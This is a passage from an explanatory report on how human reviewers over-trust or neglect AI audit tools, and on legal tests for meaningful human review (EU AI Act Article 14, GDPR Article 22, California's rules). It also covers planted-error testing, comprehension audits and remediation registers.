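The memo costs little, but its results were mixed. It more than doubled the share of auditors who raised the warning, from 21 to 47 percent, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in requests for more testing, from 26 to 34 percent, could easily be chance. NC State University (2025), where Brazel works, publicised this weaker result, and Brazel described the 34 percent figure as "substantially better" than the result without a memo. When the researchers split the auditors by their scores on an empathy questionnaire, the memo helped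 only the more empathetic half, but this would not be a safe basis for deciding who gets a memo.

Inheriting the charts did not seem to make auditors worse at spotting the mismatch. Both groups noticed it at similar rates and were similarly confident that the charts were reliable, but they differed in what they did next. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to psychological ownership, an auditor's feeling that a test is their own and that they are responsible for its findings. Auditors who had helped to develop the charts rated this feeling at 4.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who had inherited them rated it at 3.6. Li, Brazel and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in the published version of the article.

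A final group had only the underlying data and no charts, and 53 percent of them raised the warning, compared with 21 percent of auditors who inherited charts without a memo. Inheriting ready-made charts may therefore have been worse than having none. However, the auditors without charts spent 42 percent longer on the data than those who had helped to develop the charts, and a firm that buys an audit tool to save time is unlikely to accept the extra hours.

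Few auditors will build the language model behind their audit tool, so most will be in the same position as the people who inherited Sam's charts. The effect may not carry over fully, because an explicit finding is harder to ignore without comment. An auditor has to spot the problem in a chart, while an AI tool's output usually describes it in words and may also include a draft of the report.

Radiologists, like auditors, combine a machine's output with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, although the two overlap. An auditor could make the same mistake by counting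 the tool's conclusion and their own as two separate confirmations when both came from reading the same policy.

### Whether an AI label changes the response

In these experiments, people responded to a tool's content, design and origin all at once. Two other experiments changed only whether people believed the content came from an AI or a person.

Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) summarises an experiment on people who receive audit results. Cassandra Estep, Emily Griffith and Nikki MacKenzie studied 115 financial executives, most of them chief executives, finance chiefs or controllers. Each valued a patent for a fictitious company after seeing an auditor's estimate. The researchers varied whether the estimate came from a human auditor or the audit firm's AI system, and whether the company used human specialists or AI for its own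 valuations.

When the company used only human specialists, executives found the AI's estimate almost as reasonable as a human auditor's. When the company used AI, they preferred the AI's estimate, and they moved nearly 20 percent closer to the auditor's figure when it came from AI than when it came from a person. The difference was $1,045,391 on this one patent.

The business school concludes that financial managers trust AI. That seems a fair description, and it counts against the idea that managers will dismiss a finding simply because software produced it. But a patent has no single correct value, so the experiment can't show whether the executives were right to move further. They might have been sensibly open to good evidence, or trusted a number because their own company produced its numbers the same way.

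In an experiment with a known correct grade, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a student's exercise that had already been graded 5 out of 10. In one version the grade was too harsh, because the work deserved 8, and in the other it was too lenient, because the work deserved 2. The teachers could work out the fair grade from a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Half were told that a colleague had given the grade, and half that an AI had.

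The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

| | Grade labelled as a colleague's | Grade labelled as an AI's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh grade (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points out | 1.58 points out |
| Lenient grade (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points out | 1.81 points out |

The AI label made teachers worse at correcting the harsh grade, with a raw difference of 0.20 points. After adjusting for differences between teachers, such as subject, county and experience, Goulas and colleagues estimate the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 percent of the gap under the human label. The label made no detectable difference for the lenient grade.

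The errors that remained under both labels matter more than the label itself. Teachers were still off by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, even with every answer already marked for them. Much of the apparent deference to AI may be deference to any existing grade.

It is also unclear why the AI label mattered only for harsh grades. Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seems competent. But the teachers rated the grader's competence after choosing their own grade, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both versions. In an audit, the counterpart of a harsh grade is a false alarm. If the pattern holds there, reviewers would be more reluctant to dismiss a false alarm raised by an AI than one raised by a person, and organisations would spend money fixing things that weren't broken. But the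 teachers weren't reviewing an audit, and their task lacked the ambiguity and workload of a real audit review.

### Buyers and the Delve case

Most people who rely on an audit see only the finished report and assume that someone checked it. A dispute over Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, shows how much can depend on that assumption.

Many of Delve's customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses a company's controls, such as those for security and privacy. Businesses often ask for one before they trust a supplier with their data. Delve promised to use AI to reduce the work of getting a report, and investors valued the company at about $300 million.

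In March 2026, an anonymous writer using the name DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former customer, accused Delve of fraud. Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026) reports the writer's allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were almost identical except for the customer's name, logo and signature. The writer also alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) adds that the identical text, from a leaked spreadsheet of draft reports, allegedly included the same grammatical mistakes. The most serious allegation was that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before any independent review, and that the audit firms merely approved them.

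Delve denies this and calls the accusations misleading. It says it is an automation platform that gathers information for independent, licensed auditors, who write the final reports and opinions, and that it does not issue compliance reports itself. It also says that customers choose their own auditor, and that what the writer calls pre-filled evidence is a set of templates to help teams document their processes. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, describes the matter as still unfolding and notes that Delve disputes aspects of the claims.

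The matching text is weaker evidence than the timing of the conclusions, because audit reports contain a lot of standard wording and shared templates would reproduce shared mistakes. The identical wording could be harmless if the auditor tested the evidence before using a template to write up the result. But if the auditor received a finished conclusion and signed it without checking the evidence, there was no human review in any useful sense, whatever was written in the report.

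The case also fits automation bias poorly, because the writer alleges that Delve used little AI and left customers with mostly manual work. Buyers trusted a signature that seemed to guarantee an independent check, and they would have had the same problem if people had written every word of the reports. A buyer who received one report could not have seen that hundreds of others matched it.

Buyers could still have asked more questions. According to Mondaq, such allegations are probably not the norm, but organisations often accept SOC 2 reports without looking at what was tested, when, or how independent the auditor was. Some treat a report about a past period as proof that a supplier is secure today. A clean report also suits almost everyone who handles it, because the supplier wants the sale and the buyer's purchasing team wants to finish the deal.

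### What predicts each error

Workload is the most obvious influence, and it can lead to either over-trust or neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on automated advice. But a busy auditor can also save time by ignoring a flag, especially if many earlier flags were false. In an experiment with practising auditors, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) found that a higher rate of false alarms made them less sceptical about the red flags a tool identified, which in auditing means less willing to pursue them. A tool that raises 18 false alarms for every 17 real problems could easily lead its users to stop checking its flags.

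People under pressure may choose whichever response takes the least effort. For the students auditing the chatbot, that meant submitting a report the AI had already written. For the Dutch auditors, who were about to go over budget, it meant not following up the red flag. Neither experiment varied the pressure, so this is an interpretation rather than a finding. It implies that the same reviewers could over-trust one tool and neglect another, so an organisation should check which response each tool makes easier.

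Who designed the tool matters for similar reasons. People who had no part in building a test seem to feel less responsible for its results, and the Dutch auditors responded by doing less. If a tool drafts its own reports, doing less would mean accepting the draft. The experiment with executives suggests that familiarity also matters, since they gave more weight to an auditor's AI when their own company used AI. A bank that already uses AI for lending might therefore accept an AI auditor's conclusions more readily than other banks would, even when those conclusions are wrong.

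The evidence on how seeing an AI's verdict first affects people's judgment is suggestive but limited. In the chatbot study, students often rejected or rewrote the AI's ideas for attacks, which they had to try out themselves, but rarely changed its finished assessments and reports. Park and colleagues distinguish help that gives people material to think with from help that does the thinking for them. However, they did not compare students who saw the Detector's assessment first with students who first had to commit to their own. The experiment with teachers can't isolate the effect of seeing a verdict first either, because all the teachers saw the wrong grade before choosing their own.

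The last influence is selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice that fits what one already believes and discount advice that doesn't. In one experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's prediction than a human expert's, which counts against a general bias towards machines. A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it again made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

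An audit reviewer with a stake in the outcome could be selective in the same way. A head of lending who wants to keep a profitable product might accept a clean result without opening the files, but demand a full re-examination of a bad one. The reviewer's average trust in the tool would look reasonable because the over-trust and neglect would cancel out.

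## What a human review must include to change the outcome

A bank's policy might state that an auditor reviews every finding its audit tool produces, and this can be true even if the auditor clicks "approve" 300 times a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves 96 seconds per finding, which is too little time to search a second folder for a missing bias test.

### Policy, practice and proof

Another legal commentary from Mondaq distinguishes three things that organisations call a "control". The stated control is the commitment in a policy or contract. The operating control is whatever makes people keep that commitment in their daily work. The evidence of operation is the record that they kept it. At the bank, the operating control might be a step that keeps each finding out of the report until an auditor has opened the files and made a decision. The evidence might be a note that the fourth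 model's test was found in another folder.

Any of these can exist without the others. A careful auditor may leave no record, and a log can show an auditor's name beside 300 findings they never read.

To change the outcome, a reviewer needs access to the underlying evidence, because a tool's written reason for a finding may leave out a document that contradicts the finding. The reviewer also needs time and competence. At the bank, competence includes knowing that the tool checks whether a test file exists but not whether the file is blank.

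Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the output without penalty. Mondaq's commentary treats this as a practical matter, since incentives can implicitly reward speed or agreement. For example, an auditor whose bonus depends on closing findings within two days has a financial reason not to reject a finding, even when allowed to.

Knowing which of these is missing helps in choosing a remedy. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow a system without consulting available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. More time might help an auditor who never opened the second folder, but it would probably do little for one who found the test there and still confirmed that it was missing. Jovchevski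 and colleagues also argue that mistakes caused by an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias. If so, warning an overloaded auditor about the bias won't help much.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out what human overseers of high-risk AI systems need. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The article binds the provider, which is the organisation that develops a system or has it developed under its own name. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a distance, at least two competent people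 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that its duty concerning automation bias is awkwardly placed, because the provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but over-reliance happens at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and sets the reviewer's workload. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, but the duty concerning automation bias doesn't extend to deployers. A vendor might therefore put a warning on the screen, and a bank using the system might still give its auditor 300 findings a day.

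Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system, an authority would need to know the right decision, and many oversight decisions have no clear right answer.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet because the AI Omnibus postponed the deadlines for high-risk systems, which were originally August 2026 and August 2027. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight. It also weakens a separate duty that affects reviewers' competence. Organisations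 previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, and now they have to take measures to support that literacy.

Most governance audit tools probably fall outside Article 14. The National Law Review lists the stand-alone high-risk uses, which include credit scoring, worker management and law enforcement. A bank's credit-scoring model is on that list, but a tool that checks whether the bank tested the model does not itself score credit. A hospital tool that checks which employees opened which patients' files is more likely to be covered, because it monitors individual workers. If that tool is high-risk and the hospital built it for its own use, the hospital has the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

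### Scores that decide in practice

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, makes it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. The case is usually known as *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved.

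A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

The German court hearing her case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and it must come with safeguards. Without this ruling, the woman would have had no way to get an explanation. The agency wouldn't have owed her one, because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated.

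A finding that a bank skipped a bias test isn't about an individual, so Article 22 doesn't cover it. A finding that a nurse opened the wrong files might be covered if the hospital disciplines nearly everyone the tool flags. The ruling is also a useful model for other audits. If a company rejects every supplier with a compliance score below 80, whoever calculates the score is effectively choosing the suppliers. But the court didn't say what percentage of decisions must follow a score before the reliance counts as strong.

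### California's definition of human involvement

California has defined the reviewer's job more directly. Its rules on automated decisions cover technology that uses personal information to replace, or "substantially replace", human decision-making. They apply to significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Companies must comply by 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

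A system falls outside these rules if a person is genuinely involved in the decision. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition, which requires the reviewer to:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer falls short on any of these, the company has to tell people about the technology, explain on request how it was used and, in many cases, let them opt out.

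An earlier draft, recorded in ETO AGORA's *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, also covered scores that a human reviewer used as a primary factor in a significant decision, which is close to the SCHUFA test. The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed the draft after public comments. Critics argued that a token reviewer would now be enough to escape the rules, and asked the agency to require adequate time and address automation bias. The agency replied in *FSOR Appendix B* that analysing an output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. The definition itself doesn't mention time, so this depends on the agency's interpretation.

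The European and Californian tests could give different results for the same bank. Suppose a loan officer studies every application, is free to overrule the credit score, and agrees with it 97 percent of the time. California would probably count this as human involvement. A European court might still find that the score plays the determining role.

| Rule | What it examines | When it would apply to an audit tool |
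| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 14, EU AI Act | Whether the system's design lets people understand and override it | If the tool is itself high-risk, for example because it monitors workers |
| Article 22, GDPR | Whether an automated result largely determines a decision about a person | If its findings seriously affect individuals |
| California's rules | Whether a reviewer understands, analyses and can change the result | If it replaces human judgement in a significant decision about a person |

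An audit of whether an organisation follows its own policies will usually meet none of these conditions. Its managers could still apply the tests, and California's is probably the easiest to use because it describes what one reviewer must do with one result.

### Judging before seeing the tool's verdict

The bank could ask an auditor to decide whether a model has a valid bias test before the auditor sees the tool's answer. Some experimental evidence from outside auditing supports this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think harder, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's advice. The more demanding designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

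Reviewers who judge first can also neglect correct advice from the AI. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. An auditor who has already judged a control to be sound might likewise resist a correct finding against it. And if the auditor has to examine every item first, the tool saves little time. It seems more sensible to require a first judgment only for a random sample and for the findings with the most serious consequences.

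Jovchevski and colleagues suggest adding friction with software that prompts people to reflect on a recommendation or gives them reasons to doubt it. Their argument is mainly philosophical, so an organisation would need to test whether its reviewers think harder or just click through the prompts.

### Sampling what the tool passed

To find what a tool missed, reviewers have to open some of the items it passed. If a share f of those items is faulty, the number of random checks needed for a probability P of finding at least one is roughly:

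n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give the results for a related kind of check:

| Share of items that are faulty | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A reviewer therefore needs only a small sample to discover that a tool fails often, but a large one to find rare failures. In the earlier example of 200 controls, the tool wrongly passed 3 of the 165 it rated as sound. A reviewer would have to examine 88 of the 165 for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. The formula gives a higher number because it assumes a very large pool. An organisation worried about rare but serious failures would do better to direct some of its checks at the controls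 where a failure would do the most harm.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure over-trust is to give reviewers output known to be wrong. Aviation researchers did this in a 1992 simulator study that Jovchevski and colleagues describe. Some pilots used an automated checklist with an instruction to shut down the engine that wasn't on fire. Of these pilots, 75 percent shut it down, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist.

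A bank could run a similar test on its auditors. Suppose the head of audit plants 40 wrong findings in a month's output, each contradicted by a document the auditor can open. The auditor rejects 12 of them and approves 28, a catch rate of 30 percent. With only 40 planted errors, the auditor's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent.

In the same month, the tool produces 500 real findings. The auditor approves 470 of them, or 94 percent, and a manager might take this as a sign that the tool is accurate. But the 30 rejections include only the errors that the auditor caught. If all 30 rejections were correct, and real errors are about as easy to catch as planted ones, then:

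wrong findings = rejections / catch rate = 30 / 0.30 = 100

The tool was wrong 100 times, and the auditor approved 70 of those errors. A more careful auditor who caught 36 of the 40 planted errors could have had exactly the same approval rate with a much better tool:

| Catch rate on planted errors | Approval rate on real findings | Estimated wrong findings | Wrong findings approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
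| 30% | 94% | 100 | 70 |
| 90% | 94% | about 33 | about 3 |

The two rows have the same approval rate and differ only in their catch rate. The careful and careless auditors in the earlier example likewise had the same agreement rate.

An auditor who rejected every finding would catch all 40 planted errors, so the test should also include findings known to be correct and count how many the auditor wrongly dismisses. Crude errors will make reviewers look better than they are. Planting too many errors can do the same, because people are better at spotting things that appear often. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people missed 7 percent of targets that appeared in half of the images and 30 percent of targets that appeared in 1 percent of them. The head of audit also has to remove every planted finding before the report goes out, since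 any left in would be a false accusation.

### Recording disagreements

An organisation can also learn from ordinary reviews if it records each time a reviewer overrules the tool and why. If auditors keep rejecting the tool's findings about missing tests because the tests are in a second folder, someone can give the tool access to that folder. If one auditor rejects a tenth of the findings and a colleague with similar files rejects none, a manager has a reason to check both auditors' reviews.

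Support for such a log comes more from auditing practice than from experiments, and a badly designed log could do harm. If auditors must write a paragraph to reject a finding but can approve it with one click, a tired auditor will be tempted to approve. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove that temptation, although auditors could paste in the same sentence each time.

Reviewers also need to record their reasons when they make each decision. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits*, some airline pilots later remembered warning signs that had never appeared. An auditor asked months later why they approved a finding could just as sincerely describe a check that never took place.

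### Testing whether people understand what they sign

In an October 2026 paper, Bodkin and colleagues propose a more demanding measure for AI companies, where models write most of the code and employees may approve work they don't understand. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles an oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. Those questioned may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer for them.

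At least one person has to be able to explain each important aspect of the work. The auditors look for understanding that existed when the team approved the work, so they give little notice and discount rehearsed answers. They then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. After a fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. The team can appeal, and a poor result isn't supposed to affect anyone's performance review.

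The same idea could work for governance audits. An examiner might ask the bank's auditor why one of the four findings was wrong, which files support the other three, and what kinds of problem the tool can't detect. An auditor who had only clicked "approve" would struggle to answer. If 25 percent of the bank's reviews were this poor, examining 17 randomly chosen reviews each quarter would give the bank a 99 percent chance of catching at least one.

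Bodkin and colleagues offer more evidence that the problem exists than that their solution works. They found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They don't report a trial in which comprehension audits led to better decisions. An auditor could explain a finding well and still be wrong about it, so it would make sense to combine comprehension audits with planted errors, which test the auditor's decision directly.

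### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

Reviewers might check more carefully if they expect to answer for their decisions. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students flew a simulated aircraft with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of those events and followed fewer of the wrong instructions than students who weren't accountable.

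What people are accountable for probably matters a lot. An auditor who has to justify the accuracy of each decision is in a similar position to those students. But if auditors have to justify a backlog instead, they are accountable for speed, and the easiest way to clear the backlog is to approve everything.

In the 1998 cockpit study, by contrast, making professional pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more often and make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 paper from the same research programme to argue that comprehension audits would make staff more careful. That paper also concerned people who perceived themselves to be accountable,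 so it doesn't establish that an employer can make staff feel accountable by testing them.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had participants choose job applicants with help from an AI system. The researchers told some participants that they were responsible for the decision and others that the system could make errors. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder of responsibility didn't. Being told that you are responsible for a choice is a weaker form of accountability than having to explain it to someone.

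These results give little support to a policy that only declares the reviewer responsible. They give more support to a bank telling auditors how the tool tends to fail and asking them to justify particular decisions, although none of the experiments involved auditors.

### Green's objection: review can make a bad tool acceptable

Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that they require oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide. The promise of oversight then legitimises flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism of a tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. This lets both the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the tool's faults. The economist Johannes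 Walter similarly says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts the tool. He doesn't conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone.

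A defender of human review could reply that people's poor performance depends partly on how organisations design the review. The students in the 2000 experiment did better when they were accountable for accuracy, and people relied less on bad advice when the software made them think first. Even with imperfect review, a tool that reads all 40 files may also find more problems than an auditor who reads five. The policies Green examined covered government algorithms, many of which affect people's liberty or benefits, whereas a wrong audit finding often only creates some unnecessary work for an organisation.

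These replies work only if somebody measures how well the review catches errors. A bank whose auditor catches 30 percent of planted errors can't honestly cite human review as a reason to trust its compliance score. Green demands evidence before adoption, which seems right, and a bank can easily get that evidence by running a planted-error test on a trial version before it buys the tool.

### Elish's objection: the reviewer takes the blame

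In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares people who oversee automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When a complex system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, even if they had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, but a light on the control panel had misled them into thinking an open valve was closed.

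An auditor who approves 300 findings a day is in a similar position. If one turns out to be badly wrong, the log will show the auditor's name, but not the name of the manager who set the quota or the vendor whose tool left out the key document. An organisation could make this worse if it concluded from the accountability experiments only that reviewers should face consequences.

One possible reply is that people can be held responsible for what they control. An auditor can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a document they had the time and access to read. The manager should answer for the workload, and whoever chose the tool should answer for its known faults. Bodkin and colleagues' proposal partly works this way, because a failed exam pauses releases and makes an executive responsible for the remedy, while the people who took the exam are protected from discipline.

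Good records can also protect reviewers. If the bank's log includes how many findings the auditor received that day and which files the tool made available, a manager will find it much harder to blame the auditor personally for a 96-second review.

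## Who decides on a fix, and how the decision is recorded and checked

After an auditor confirms a finding, a manager has to decide what to do about it. If one of the bank's credit-scoring models has missed its yearly bias test, the bank has five options.

| Decision | What it means for the untested model | Who should be able to choose it | What the record needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the problem | Run the test | The head of lending, as remediation owner | The action, a deadline and the evidence that will prove completion |
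| Reduce the risk another way | Have a loan officer reconsider every application the model refuses | The head of lending, with the risk department's agreement | How the substitute works, what risk remains and when the arrangement ends |
| Stop using the system | Switch the model off and have staff assess applications | The head of lending or a more senior manager | The date, and proof that nothing else still uses the model's scores |
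| Accept the risk | Leave the model untested | An executive with authority over losses of that size | The risk, the reason, a signature and an expiry date |
| Reject the finding | Argue that the policy doesn't cover this model | Managers can dispute the finding, but the auditor decides whether it stands | Both sides' reasons and evidence |

This division of authority is a sensible default, not a legal rule, and each organisation has to write its own. It should at least distinguish accepting a risk from rejecting a finding. A head of lending who thinks the missing test costs too much should ask for a risk acceptance, because rejecting the finding would mean denying that the test is missing.

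Accepting a risk can be reasonable, for example when the bank will soon retire the model. But the executive who signs is accepting a risk that falls mostly on other people, since a biased model harms the applicants it wrongly refuses before it costs the bank any money. A signature also can't make an unlawful practice lawful, and if a law requires the test, the signature mainly proves that the bank knew the test hadn't been done.

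### Where the auditor's power ends

Under the IIA's standards, auditors who disagree with managers about a recommendation must follow a set procedure that lets both sides explain their positions. Once the two sides have settled on actions, the auditors must ask about progress, check the fixes in proportion to the risk, and keep a record of each action's status. If managers miss a deadline, the auditors must get an explanation and write it down.

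The head of internal audit then judges whether the delay amounts to accepting more risk than the organisation tolerates. This rule is useful because it is easier for a manager who doesn't want to fix something to let the deadline pass than to refuse.

A head of internal audit who concludes that management has accepted too much risk must raise it with senior management and, if that doesn't settle the matter, with the board. The standards don't make the head of internal audit responsible for resolving the risk, and the board may side with management. The auditor can't order a measure such as a bias test, but keeps some control over the record by being able to refuse to confirm that the test was done.

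The standards leave many practical details to each organisation. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the international accountancy body ACCA, advises auditors to agree these with management in advance, including how to treat a half-finished fix, whom to tell about an overdue one, and which auditor may clear an action. Some fixes need testing over a period before anyone can confirm them. For example, a single good week wouldn't prove that loan officers now reconsider every refusal. IIA-Australia recommends tracking every action until it is formally closed and reporting progress to senior management and the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees auditing.

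Under GAO's standards for American government audits, auditors planning new work must ask about earlier findings on the same subject and evaluate whether managers corrected the problems that matter to the new audit. The next related audit could be years away, so public audit bodies also track their recommendations in between. For example, the web page for GAO (2021), a review of how federal agencies use facial recognition, gives a status for each recommendation to each agency. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the US tax agency, the IRS, lists unimplemented corrective actions in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). Publishing this information can embarrass an agency but doesn't compel it to act.

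### One finding in the register

Organisations usually keep these decisions in a register of findings. A register that someone else can check needs more than the owner and due date that an audit report already gives. Here is an invented entry from the bank:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Finding | The model that sets credit-card limits last had a bias test on 14 August 2025. Policy requires one every 12 months. |
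| Evidence | The audit tool found no newer test in the model's folder. On 2 October 2026 an auditor searched the shared archive and asked the developers, who confirmed that none exists. |
| Severity | High: the model handles about 900 applications a month, and nobody would notice a bias without a test |
| Remediation owner | Ann Keller, head of card lending |
| Deadline | 4 December 2026 (original date, no extensions) |
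| Decision | Fix. Until the test is complete, a loan officer reconsiders every refusal. |
| Reason | The bank plans to use the model until 2029, and the test takes about ten working days |
| Approver | The chief risk officer, who signed on 7 October 2026 and must also sign any extension |
| Closure check | An auditor confirms that the test covers the version now in use, repeats it on a sample of applications, and checks that loan officers reconsidered the refusals |

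If the test reveals bias, the auditor can still close this entry, because the finding was only that the test was missing. The bias becomes a new finding with its own owner and deadline. Without the new finding, the bank could close the matter even though the test showed that its model discriminates.

Recording the reason lets someone notice when it stops being true. If the bank had accepted the risk because it was about to retire the model, but then kept the model, the acceptance should lapse. In a 2026 post for the Oxford Business Blog, Eva Erpenbach describes a wider version of this problem. A tool approved for summarising documents may later be used to rank or screen them, or a vendor's update may change how it behaves, without anyone starting a new review. She wants boards to check periodically whether a system still does the job they approved.

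### How the register fails

If the bank's AI governance committee were the remediation owner instead of Ann Keller, each member could assume that another would order the test, and the auditor would have nobody in particular to ask when the deadline passed. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) describes a similar problem at the IRS, where several bodies oversaw individual uses of AI but none was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency. A committee shouldn't be the remediation owner, but it could sensibly approve Keller's plan, since committees can be good at weighing a risk that affects several departments.

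Now suppose Keller is the owner but can move the deadline herself. She is busy in December, so she moves it by 60 days, and she does the same in February, April and June. By August 2027 the model has gone almost two years without a test, and the register has never shown the finding as late. Each extension was in effect a 60-day risk acceptance that nobody else approved. Banning extensions would be too strict, because some fixes take longer than planned. Keeping the original date visible and requiring the chief risk officer to sign each extension would be enough to expose the pattern.

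Finally, suppose Keller can close the finding alone. She uploads a test report and marks the entry complete, but the report covers the model's previous version, and she may not have noticed. An auditor who repeated the test would notice. The practitioners in the chatbot study wanted a similar check, rerunning a successful attack after a fix.

Outside auditors can also rely on the owner's word. In its 2021 review, GAO found that IRS criminal investigators had used non-federal facial recognition systems without tracking which ones. It recommended that the IRS track their use and assess the risks to privacy and accuracy. Biometric Update's *IRS buys Clearview access in facial recognition reversal* reports that the IRS set up an approval and tracking process in December 2022, and GAO closed the tracking recommendation as implemented. It also reports that in May 2024 IRS officials said the investigators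 hadn't used such systems since December 2022 and had "no plans to use the technology in the future", and that GAO closed the risk assessment recommendation as no longer valid.

In March 2026 the investigators bought a $63,000 subscription to Clearview AI, a service that compares photographs with images collected from the internet. Their intentions had changed in less than two years, and auditors can't test intentions. GAO's decision to close the recommendation was understandable, because there is little point in assessing a technology that nobody intends to use, but it could have kept the recommendation open or closed it on condition that any purchase would reopen it. The IRS did have other safeguards by 2026, including the approval process and a new policy that presumes facial matching of criminal suspects to be high-impact.

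### Blocking a release until someone signs

In each of these failures, delay lets the model keep running while the finding sits in the register. For new releases, an organisation can reverse that default by blocking any release that fails a check until the team fixes the problem or an authorised person signs an exception, so Keller would no longer benefit from waiting. *Governance-as-Code* also allows this arrangement.

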